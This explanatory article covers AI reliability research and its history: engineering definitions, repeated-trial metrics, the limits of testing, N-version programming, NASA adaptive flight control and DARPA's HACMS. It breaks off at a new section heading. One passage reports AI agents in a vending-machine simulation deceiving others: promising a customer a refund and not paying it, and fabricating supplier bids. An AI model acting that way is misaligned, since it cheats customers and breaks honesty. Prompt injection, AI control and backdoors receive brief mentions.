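# AI Reliability Research: What It Is and What Governments Have Funded

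## What reliability means for an AI system

AI reliability research studies whether an artificial intelligence system does its job every time under stated conditions, and how people can tell. It grew out of reliability engineering, which developed in the 1950s to deal with electronic equipment that kept breaking down, and it borrows much of that field's vocabulary. The systems studied range from image classifiers to AI agents, which are AI systems (today mostly language models) connected to software tools so that they can carry out a sequence of actions, such as looking up an order, writing to a customer and making a payment. Universities, companies and standards bodies do this research. Governments have funded it for decades, sometimes as "reliability" but often as assurance, trustworthiness, robustness or control.

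The term "reliability" causes confusion because engineers use it for something fairly exact, while funding agencies often use it for nearly everything that could make an AI system dependable. As a result, two programmes described as research on reliable AI may share no experiments.

### The engineering definition

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US government's measurement and standards agency, NIST, defines reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", "for a given ..." and "under given conditions". NIST took this definition from an international technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723. The document is part of NIST's framework for managing AI risk, which the agency is now revising.

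A definition of reliability needs limits on running time and operating conditions. Without them, every machine would count as unreliable, because anything breaks if it runs for long enough or in bad enough conditions. *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson's textbook on system safety, gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes worked, but in circumstances their design did not cover, so nobody would say they failed. Leveson also concludes that where nobody has specified or even assumed any requirements, there can be no failure, because any behaviour is acceptable. This makes it hard to say when a general-purpose chatbot has failed, since its makers offer it for almost any use but list requirements for few of them.

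The Bureau of Indian Standards cites a looser definition from another international standard, ISO/IEC 22989, in which reliability is the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". This definition doesn't specify a time period or operating conditions, so a system could meet it by working well for a short time under easy conditions.

NIST, again following TS 5723, uses the related term "robustness" for a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances", including uses that nobody anticipated. Reliability in the strict sense concerns how often a system fails under fixed conditions, while robustness concerns how its performance holds up when conditions change. In practice, researchers often treat robustness as part of reliability, since conditions vary in any real job.

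### What a reliability claim needs

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that calling a system reliable is meaningful only when the claim comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. They draw these three as the corners of a "reliability triangle".

For example, an agent that handles refunds for an online shop might read a customer's message, look up the order, check the shop's policy, and then pay, decline or pass the case to a person. The definition of failure has to cover wrong outcomes, such as paying the wrong sum. For Pan and colleagues, it also has to cover unacceptable ways of reaching a right outcome, so an agent that pays the correct sum after opening a stranger's account has failed. So has an agent that reaches a correct answer through invalid reasoning, while one that stops to ask for help because its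 information is incomplete has succeeded. Under that last rule alone, an agent that referred every claim to a person would have a perfect record, but Pan and colleagues also include unnecessary overrides and the cost of human review among the things to measure.

The envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions that the claim covers. For the refund agent, it might be refund requests in English, for orders less than ninety days old, while the order database is running. The claim does not apply outside the envelope, just as the brake makers made no promise about stopping in two metres.

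Evidence of reliability comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it goes out of date. If the shop changes the model, the instructions, the refund policy or a software tool, the old results describe the previous system, and somebody has to repeat the tests that the change affects. The supplier may update the model every few months, so an agent can need retesting far more often than a steel beam, whose test certificate stays valid for decades.

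Pan and colleagues specify all three parts of the triangle for self-driving cars on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. A failure is a disengagement, meaning that the car left autonomous mode. The envelope is public-road testing by four companies under the state's rules. The evidence is the 479 disengagements that the companies had to report and the miles that their cars drove. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224 against 58 for Zoox, but Zoox's rate per thousand miles was about seven times as high, at 0.593 against 0.083. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month. Waymo's rate also appeared to improve, but the change was indistinguishable from zero once the analysis allowed for the scatter in its monthly figures. The data covers only disengagements, so it omits anything dangerous that a car did while nobody took over.

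Many incident reports exist for AI agents, but Pan and colleagues know of no field log that records agents' failures together with the number of tool calls or hours of work over which they occurred. Without such a measure of use, comparable to mileage for vehicles, researchers can't calculate a failure rate from the incident reports.

### Why an average is not enough

Capability here means what a system can do, and developers usually report it as an average success rate on a set of tasks. That average doesn't measure everything reliability depends on.

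Two refund agents can each succeed 90% of the time but fail in different ways. The first handles 90% of claims correctly on every attempt and gets the other 10% wrong on every attempt. The second can handle any claim but has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt. A benchmark that tries each task once would give both a score of about 90%.

If each agent attempts every task eight times and we count only the tasks it completes on all eight attempts, Fixed still scores 90%, but Random scores $0.9^8$, or about 43%. Researchers call this measure all-of-k success and write it pass^k, where k is the number of attempts.

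Let $p_t$ be an agent's chance of completing task $t$ on a single attempt, and suppose the attempts are independent. The ordinary success rate is the average of $p_t$ over all tasks, and all-of-k success is the average of $p_t^k$. For Fixed, every $p_t$ is either 1 or 0, so the two rates are equal. For Random, every $p_t$ is 0.9, so all-of-k success is $0.9^k$, or about 43% when $k = 8$. Any other agent with the same 90% average falls somewhere between them because $x^k$ is a convex function. A benchmark score of 90% is therefore compatible with all-of-8 success anywhere from 43% to 90%, and the score alone doesn't show where in that range an agent lies.

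Which agent is better depends on the task. If the tenth that Fixed gets wrong is, say, orders paid for with gift cards, the shop can send those to a person and trust the agent with the rest. The shop can't do this with Random, whose failures follow no pattern. But where someone can easily spot and undo a mistake, Random is better because it can try again. Its chance of failing the same task eight times in a row is one in a hundred million, while Fixed will fail the same tenth every time. Retrying is poorly suited to refunds because the shop has already sent the money.

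*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) also criticizes accuracy scores because they don't distinguish an agent that fails on predictable tasks from one that fails equally often but at random, or a formatting slip from a deleted file. The paper proposes twelve additional metrics and argues that a weak system can be highly reliable within a limited range of tasks while a strong one is not. Whether reliability will eventually improve as systems become more capable is a separate, disputed question.

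Even benchmarks meant to measure reliability can end up scoring average performance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a test of "long-horizon agentic reliability" in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, dealing with delayed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The main score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. By the definitions above, this score measures capability over a long task. An agent that made large profits in three runs and went bankrupt in two could outscore one that made a modest profit in all five.

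### Which question belongs where

The same refund agent shows the difference between capability, reliability and robustness, which people often confuse. Capability is whether the agent can read a receipt, find the order and apply the policy at all. Reliability is whether it treats the same valid claim the same way from day to day and month to month, within its envelope. Robustness is whether it still works when a customer writes "I want my money back" instead of "please process a refund", or when the order database starts to list its columns in a different order.

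Alignment concerns whether a system pursues the aims its developers and users intend. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a simulation in which several models had one instruction, to maximise the bank balance after a year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3. Its methods included agreeing to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar and then not doing so. Greater capability did not prevent such behaviour. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in a later run, Claude Opus 5 raised the record to an average of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids.

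Whether the withheld refund was a reliability failure depends on how failure is defined. The agent followed its instruction, since keeping the money raised the balance, but it did not do what any shop owner would want from a refund desk. By the shop owner's standard, an agent that withheld refunds from every customer would be perfectly consistent and would fail every time. Repeated runs cannot settle which definition to use. Much of the overlap between reliability and alignment depends on who writes that definition and how well they write it.

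Safety concerns harm. An agent can reliably pay every valid claim on time and still cause harm by attaching another customer's bank details to each receipt. Security concerns people who want the system to misbehave, such as a customer who hides an instruction in a message ("approve this claim and skip the check") and collects money the shop does not owe.

### Reliable and unsafe

Leveson argues that neither reliability nor safety implies the other, and that the two sometimes conflict. This is the distinction people most often resist, because they assume that a system that never fails must be safe.

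Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent to Mars, the movement produced spurious signals, which were expected. The onboard software treated them as a sign of touchdown, as its engineers had specified, and shut off the descent engines, causing the spacecraft to crash. The legs and the software had both worked, but the designers had missed an interaction between them. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026), a paper on an MIT system-safety site, makes the same point against the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose well-known theory of accidents focuses on failures and so overlooks accidents in which every part works.

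The equivalent is easy to build from software agents. Suppose the refund agent is instructed to pay any claim that the fraud filter has not flagged, and the filter flags nothing while it is offline for an hour of scheduled maintenance. The shop then pays every claim made during that hour, fraudulent or not, even though each part meets its specification.

A whole system can be reliable and still be unsafe. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. The lander example could be read as showing only that reliable parts can make an unreliable system, because the lander as a whole failed. Conversely, human operators have prevented accidents by ignoring the specified procedure, which is unreliable behaviour by definition. For an AI agent, the conflict between safety and reliability is usually a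 choice between stopping and carrying on. Every extra condition that makes the refund agent stop and wait for a person lowers the risk of a harmful payment but raises the number of claims it fails to finish.

Computer scientists have a standard vocabulary for reliability and related properties. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) use "dependability" as the umbrella term. It covers reliability ("continuity of correct service"), availability (readiness for correct service), safety (the absence of catastrophic consequences), integrity (the absence of improper alterations) and maintainability. Security combines availability and integrity with confidentiality, and also involves authorisation.

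The same taxonomy distinguishes faults, errors, and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure occurs when the user receives incorrect service. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current to a technician, who follows it. The outdated document is a fault, and it may lie dormant for years. When the assistant loads it, the system contains an error. The failure occurs when the technician receives the wrong advice, so there is no failure if a checking step catches the document first. Funding for reliability research can therefore go to preventing faults, tolerating them, removing them, or forecasting how many remain. Avižienis and colleagues note that preventing and tolerating faults make a system trustworthy, while removing and forecasting them give people grounds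 for confidence that it is.

The two frameworks treat bad specifications differently, which matters for AI. In Leveson's usage, a component that satisfies a bad specification has not failed. Avižienis and colleagues count a service as failed if it departs from its specification or if the specification did not adequately describe the system's function. By their definition, Claude's unpaid refund is a failure, because "maximise the balance" was a poor description of the shop's purpose. In Leveson's framework, the fault lies with whoever wrote the instruction. The definition used by Avižienis and colleagues therefore includes part of alignment in reliability.

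### The narrow and the broad usage

In the narrow usage, reliability covers natural variation and accidental faults, such as rephrased requests, slow databases and randomness in the model's output. Rabanser and colleagues explicitly adopt this scope and exclude adversarial attacks and value alignment. Standards bodies also tend to use the term narrowly. A draft from the Bureau of Indian Standards defines reliability as failure-free operation for a specified period under stated conditions, and ISO/IEC's working draft *Artificial Intelligence — Reliability assessment of AI systems* takes a statistical approach. NIST lists "valid and reliable" as one characteristic of trustworthy AI, separate from safe, secure and explainable.

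The broad usage also includes interpretability (the study of why a model behaves as it does), AI control (methods for keeping a system's actions within limits people set) and adversarial robustness (how well a system performs under deliberate attack). This usage is common in government research plans. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the US defence research agency's guide for university teams, defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", and warns that attacks can end in "a complete loss of operational reliability". The argument for including interpretability is that it makes a system's behaviour easier to predict. The White House's AI Action Plan, as quoted by the defence news site Breaking Defense, says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and that this "lack of predictability" makes advanced AI hard to use where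 lives are at stake.

The broadest list comes from *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which asked 53 specialists about 105 areas of "AI reliability and security" research, including alignment, control, interpretability and model theft. The version on the ICML conference site reports the same research, but its title and abstract use "safety" where the original uses "reliability".

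The two usages sort projects like this:

| Kind of project | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Running an agent many times on one task and counting the failures | Yes | Yes |
| Making a software tool time out to see whether the agent recovers | Yes | Yes |
| Estimating failures per mile or per tool call in the field | Yes | Yes |
| Checking whether a model's stated confidence matches its success rate | Yes | Yes |
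| Tracing which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions | No | Yes |
| Building a sandbox for an agent that may be pursuing the wrong goal | No | Yes |
| Finding back doors that an attacker planted through training data | No | Yes |
| Protecting a model's weights from theft | No | Yes |
| Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon | No | Yes |

Some cases are hard to classify in a table. Tracing a model's internal mechanisms does not measure reliability, but DARPA wants it to let operators predict the model's behaviour, and anyone can check those predictions. The work of Pan and colleagues is also hard to classify. They are reliability engineers with a strict definition, but their envelope includes the attacks that a system should expect, and they count an agent's escape from a test environment as a reliability failure because the agent left the envelope.

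It makes statistical sense to exclude attacks from the definition of reliability, because a failure rate measures how often a system fails on its usual mix of inputs, and an attacker does not send that mix. If the refund agent mishandles one message in ten thousand, ordinary customers will rarely notice. But a thief who finds that message will send nothing else, so the shop cannot use the measured rate to estimate its losses.

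The argument against the engineers' narrow definition is that accidental and malicious causes can be hard to tell apart. DARPA lists distinguishing harmless changes in data from deliberate tampering as an open research problem, so an engineer looking at a failure may not know which kind it was. Dependability researchers once restricted themselves to non-malicious faults and, as Avižienis and colleagues recount, came to see that they had addressed only part of the problem. The narrow definition is still better for judging what a grant achieved, because it produces a number that someone else can check. But few budgets follow it, and a government's figure for spending on "reliable AI" can be much larger than the amount that fits the definition.

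### How states pay for research

Governments can fund research in several ways, and the choice affects what they get. A grant pays a team, usually at a university, to pursue a question and leaves it fairly free to choose its methods. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) points to small, fast grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) as a way to fund fundamental work. A milestone contract releases money as a team reaches agreed technical targets, so it suits problems whose targets can be written down. For example, "completes 95% of these tasks on all eight attempts" would be a workable milestone, but "is understandable to its operators" would need much more precise wording. An institute gives a group of researchers several years of support around a theme. The NSF AI Research Institutes are an example, and *Statement from NSF Chief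 of Staff Brian Stone* promised new ones in response to the AI Action Plan. Governments also employ scientists directly in their own laboratories, such as NIST. Other options Kraprayoon lists are prizes, consortia with companies, and advance commitments to buy technology that does not exist yet.

The funders' documents repeatedly describe research as "forward-looking" or "pre-competitive". Forward-looking research addresses problems whose solution has no immediate commercial payoff, so DARPA expects industry to neglect them. Pre-competitive research comes before any product, so rival companies can share the results without giving away an advantage. On its *AI Forge* web page, DARPA hypothesizes that pre-competitive work on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Not all reliability work fits this description.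 Kraprayoon expects companies to fix the failures that cost them money, such as chatbots that give bad customer service. On that view, the refund agent's everyday mistakes are for the shop and its supplier to fix, while methods for finding out why an agent goes wrong after hundreds of steps could be useful to every company that builds agents.

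## 1950 to 2017: Reliability engineering and the limits of testing

Reliability engineering grew out of failures in military electronics. During the Second World War, the electronics on American bombers ran for at most 20 hours without trouble, according to the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1*, and 60% of the airborne equipment shipped to the Far East arrived damaged. The weakest parts were vacuum tubes, the glass devices that amplified and switched current before transistors replaced them. In communications sets, 60% to 75% of the tubes were failing.

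The armed forces first treated unreliable electronics as a problem with tubes. Bennett (1960), an engineer at the MITRE Corporation, traced their response from a joint Army-Navy tube committee in 1943 to an ad hoc group on the reliability of all electronic equipment in December 1950. In August 1952 the Defense Department made that group permanent as the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment (AGREE). Meanwhile, researchers had been collecting data on failures. A 1947 study by Aeronautical Radio, Inc. and Cornell University covered more than 100,000 tubes, and a handbook by Henney (1956), *Reliability Factors Ground Electronic Equipment*, also lists studies by the engineering firm Vitro and by Bell Laboratories with the Navy.

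### What the 1957 report changed

AGREE published its main report, *Reliability of Military Electronic Equipment*, in June 1957. It proposed that buyers state reliability as a number, usually the average time between failures, and that manufacturers test their equipment to show that it met that number. During the tests, the equipment ran for long periods while the temperature rose and fell, the bench shook, and the power went on and off. The Defense Department adopted this approach and later added it to its test standards. The electronics company RCA (1969) took credit for the first reliability demonstration test under AGREE.

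Before this, a contract could require a "reliable" radar without defining the word, so the two sides were left to argue about what it meant. Now the radar had to pass an acceptance test. The tests were imperfect predictors, because engineers found that equipment generally ran longer between failures in the field than in testing, but a test that underestimates reliability is still useful to a buyer.

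The handbook puts the later average for bomber electronics at more than 950 hours without trouble. Not all of that gain was due to AGREE, because transistors replaced tubes in the same period. AGREE's more lasting contribution was a procedure for using hours of testing to support a claim about a failure rate. The arithmetic behind that procedure also shows when testing becomes impractical.

### How long a test has to run

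Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ failures per hour. Its chance of running for $t$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda t}$. After such a run, testers conventionally rule out any failure rate that would have given it less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting $e^{-\lambda t} = 0.05$ gives $\lambda t = \ln 20 \approx 3$. So $t$ hours without a failure support, at 95% confidence, only the claim that the rate is below about $3/t$.

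Demonstrating reliability through testing is feasible for radios but not for flight controls. Showing that a radio averages at least 950 hours between failures takes about 2,850 hours without a failure, which thirty sets on a bench can accumulate in four days. The most critical aircraft systems are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing that takes three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even a thousand copies running side by side would need more than 300 years.

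The same rule works for tasks instead of hours. If each task has a chance $p$ of failing, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. It takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure to show that fewer than one in a thousand fails. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 tasks.

Two papers from 1993 made this limit well known among software engineers. Butler and Finelli wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* at NASA's Langley Research Center, so NASA paid for the work directly. Littlewood and Strigini, working in London and Pisa, wrote *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* with support from the European Communities' ESPRIT research programme.

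Butler and Finelli started with an objection that software doesn't wear out. A program is either correct or it isn't, so what could its failure rate mean? Their answer was that the world feeds it a random stream of inputs, and some of those inputs hit a flaw. They assumed that each input has the same small chance of doing so, which makes failures arrive at a constant rate. They also assumed independent trials and a tester who can tell right answers from wrong ones. For a system allowed one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight, they calculated an expected wait of 1,141,550 years for the first failure of a single copy. With 10,000 copies the wait was 114 years. (These figures are longer than the 340,000 years above mainly because the requirement is ten times stricter per hour.)

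These assumptions favor the tester. If the chance of failure drifts over time, the test has to be longer. If the test inputs differ from those in real use, the result doesn't measure reliability in real use. As with any reliability evidence, a change to the program can make the count outdated.

Systems that receive inputs slowly are easier to test, because the amount of testing required depends on the number of inputs rather than the hours of operation. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test took a tenth of a second, a system with one input a day could be tested to the same standard in 1.32 years, while one with ten inputs a second would need over a million years. Flight controls are like the faster system. An agent that handles separate requests is closer to the slower one, and its developer can run many copies at once, so it is quite feasible to test a claim of one failure in a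 thousand, although someone still has to check 3,000 answers.

### Attempts to get more from less testing

A reliability growth model fits a curve to the times between failures as a program is debugged, then uses it to predict how reliable the program will be after the next repair. Butler and Finelli tried this with six programs from an earlier NASA-sponsored experiment. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as testers removed the first six bugs. But the remaining bugs were the ones that rarely caused failures. They extended the curves to the required level and estimated that finding the last necessary bug would take 45,000 years for the quickest program and 680,000 for the slowest.

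Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Testing had taken 22 times as long as the system's average time between failures by the 40th failure, and 70 times as long by the 130th. Littlewood and Strigini also cited data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Another hope was that engineers know more about a program than its test record. Littlewood and Strigini examined this with Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. They represented belief about the failure rate by a gamma distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability that the program survives another $t$ hours is

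$$\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a$$

For an observer who starts out knowing nothing, they reduced this to $t_0/(t_0+t)$, where $t_0$ is the time the program has already run without failing and $t$ is the further time it must run. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours, the observer must already have watched it run for a billion without failing. Strong prior belief shortens the test, but nearly all the confidence then comes from the belief rather than the test. In one of their examples, an observer who tests for a thousand hours must start with a median of roughly a million hours to end up with a median of a million.

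A development method's track record gives only limited support for that belief. If a method has produced $n$ successful systems in $n$ attempts, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, their formula gives the chance of another success as $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight successes in eight attempts give 90%, which is respectable but far too low for a flight-control system. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

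Littlewood and Strigini defended the target of one failure per billion hours for a critical aircraft system. Even if the system met that target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Aviation certifiers set no numerical requirement for software errors and asked for good development practice instead. British nuclear guidance set a numerical limit, telling designers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 test demands without a failure could support that level. The British approach seems more honest because it requires the rest of the plant to protect against the risk that nobody can measure.

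In a 2011 retrospective, *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini stood by their argument but corrected the common belief that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000, on the reliability that can be shown. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that checks the test results were correct. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a failure probability of one in a billion per demand, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B twenty years earlier.

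### The same sum for self-driving cars

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published the calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock. They worked out how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

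That is the easiest version of the question. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that the cars' death rate is 20% below the human one would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. The same test for reported injuries would take 161 million miles, because injuries are far more common than deaths.

Kalra and Paddock took their formula from a reliability textbook. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) complained that the journal version of their paper mentions neither of the 1993 papers, although both had made the same argument for aircraft more than two decades earlier.

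RAND's assumption of a fleet of 100 cars is now out of date. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, it must have passed RAND's 275 million within days. But those miles were not free of deaths. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, fell into the road and died when another car struck him, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news report.

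RAND's human benchmark counts every death regardless of fault, so a like-for-like comparison has to include this one, even though few people would blame the Waymo car. With one death on the record, the distance needed for the same claim rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles, and any further death would raise it again. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo still lacks the mileage to analyse fatal crashes separately.

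The evidence on injuries is much stronger than the evidence on deaths. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The US insurers' research institute, using 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, also found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. Driving on the road could therefore still provide evidence about safety, but Kalra and Paddock argued that the evidence on deaths would arrive long after the cars did, and they were right. The simple formula also doesn't account for the fact that the miles cover several versions of the software and were driven mostly on city streets.

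### Twenty-seven programs for one job

If a single program can't be tested to the required level, perhaps several ordinary ones can replace it. Hardware engineers had used the same approach for years. Three computers do the same calculation, a voting device takes the majority answer, and the system fails only if at least two computers fail on the same input. If each computer fails on one in a million inputs and the failures are independent, the system fails on about three in a trillion.

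Running three copies of a program does not protect against its bugs, because every copy contains them. In the late 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification. Its appeal depended on the assumption that the teams would make unrelated mistakes. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two separately written programs in the slat and flap controls of its A310, and Swedish railways were using the idea for signals.

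Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Leveson is the safety engineer whose textbook supplied the Mars lander example. NASA funded the experiment through one grant, and the state of California and Hughes Aircraft jointly funded it through another.

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that reads simulated radar echoes and determines whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not remove the same bugs from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared their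 output with that of a separate reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that this would have happened about 126 times. The actual count was about 100 standard deviations higher. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

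The shared mistakes came from the problem itself. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, several programmers remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, but a computer's rounding can make the results differ. Students at both universities made the same errors, and in questionnaires they named surprisingly similar parts of the task as the hardest.

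Littlewood and Strigini later described why even programmers who never influence each other will produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let $q(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input $x$. Two independently written programs both fail on $x$ with probability $q(x)^2$, and the average of that over all inputs is

$$E[q^2] = (E[q])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(q)$$

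The first term is the joint failure rate if programs failed independently, and the second is the increase caused by some inputs being harder than others. Suppose 99% of inputs never cause a failure and each of the other 1% causes one program in ten to fail. Each program then fails on average once in 1,000 inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million inputs, but here they fail together once in 10,000.

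Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper was fairly cautious. It covered one problem, the programs ran to at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded that an engineer can't calculate the benefit of extra versions by multiplying failure rates, not that extra versions are useless. Other experiments supported this, and Littlewood and Strigini interpreted them as showing that separate versions do improve reliability, but by much less than they would if they failed independently.

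Butler and Finelli showed that if versions of a program do not fail independently, engineers must directly measure how often the versions fail together. That rate must be as low as the failure rate required of the whole system, so using several versions does not reduce the testing needed to demonstrate very high reliability. In their example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and the programs fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would claim that the system was about 300 times more reliable than it really is.

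Redundancy is still a sensible way to improve a mediocre system, provided somebody measures the reliability of the combined system. Interest in it has revived because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes. For the same reasons, researchers need to measure whether different AI agents fail on the same tasks.

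### NASA's neural networks in flight

Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing choices. Engineers could relax the requirement until it was testable, or stop trying to establish it by experiment. Some of their colleagues at Langley were already working on the second. In *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform*, Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991) proposed a flight computer built only from techniques that mathematics can describe completely. They chose these over more powerful and flexible methods whose behaviour engineers could study only by simulation and testing.

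A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights that it learns from data, so an inspector has no readable rules to check. NASA still had a reason to want neural networks in flight controls, because an aircraft with a jammed or missing control surface no longer responds as its designers calculated, and a network that learned the new response could help the pilot keep control. From the late 1990s, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project tried this on a modified F-15 fighter.

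A network trained on the ground and then frozen can be tested like other software, within the limits above. But a network that keeps learning in flight changes after it has been tested, so NASA paid for research on checking networks while they run. Johann Schumann and Pramod Gupta, at NASA's Ames Research Center, developed a tool that treats the network's weights as uncertain and calculates an error bar around each output. A wide bar is a sign that the network is working in conditions it hasn't learned well. Other researchers on the project looked for mathematical conditions under which the learning would stabilize.

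A narrow error bar is useful evidence that the network fits the data it has seen, if the statistical model behind the bar is right, but it doesn't establish how often the whole aircraft will fail. NASA therefore limited what the network could command and let the pilot switch back to conventional controls. In 2007, John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported on flights in which NASA engineers simulated a jammed tail surface. The adaptive network generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch but also made it prone to rolling oscillations as the pilot made corrections. The flights could reveal such a problem, but there were far too few of them to show that the failure rate was anywhere near as low as the one required of airliners.

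### HACMS and proof in place of testing

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS, which ran from 2012 to 2017, used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a written specification. University researchers had recently shown that they could take over an ordinary car remotely through its software, and Kathleen Fisher, the DARPA programme manager who started HACMS, wanted to find out whether formal verification could keep attackers out of vehicles. A proof covers every input that the specification allows for, rather than a sample of them as a test does, so the $3/t$ rule does not apply to it.

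The teams worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They sought proofs for only part of the software. Their central component was seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian centre funded largely by public money, had completed the main proof of seL4 in 2009, before HACMS began. It showed that the kernel's code does what its specification requires, and later proofs showed that the kernel can isolate programs from one another. DARPA funded the building of vehicles around the proven kernel, along with programming languages that rule out common memory errors.

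DARPA also paid a red team, a group of professional attackers, to break in. The team had easily taken over the original quadcopter, but failed to take over the rebuilt one despite weeks of access and detailed knowledge of its design. On the helicopter, the organisers let the team start with full control of an ordinary Linux system that ran the camera. The attackers could crash that system, but they could not use it to interfere with the flight, because the kernel gave it no route to the other software.

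This result is better than most in security research, and the proof is stronger evidence than the red team's failure to break in. Weeks without a break-in don't establish a failure rate, and another team with a different idea might have succeeded on the first day.

Littlewood and Strigini had pointed out in 1993 that a proof can contain a mistake, and that it applies to a description of the product, not to the product in the real world. Computer checking has greatly reduced the first problem, but HACMS still had the second. The proof of seL4 assumes that the processor behaves as its manual describes and that certain start-up code is correct, and it does not cover information that leaks through the timing of operations. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that leak data in this way. The Linux system on the helicopter had as many bugs as any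 other Linux system, and nobody had proved that the aircraft would fly well or choose a sensible route.

In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini also regretted that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without such figures, it is hard to judge how much confidence to place in a proof compared with a long test without failures.

A formal proof also requires an exact statement of the property to be proved. "This program may not write to that memory" is exact enough, but nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means to "recognise a pedestrian" or "give the customer a fair refund". Researchers working on formal verification of neural networks therefore settled for narrower properties, such as whether a small change to an image can change the network's answer.

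## 2013 to 2024: Deep learning's new failures and the defence programmes that followed

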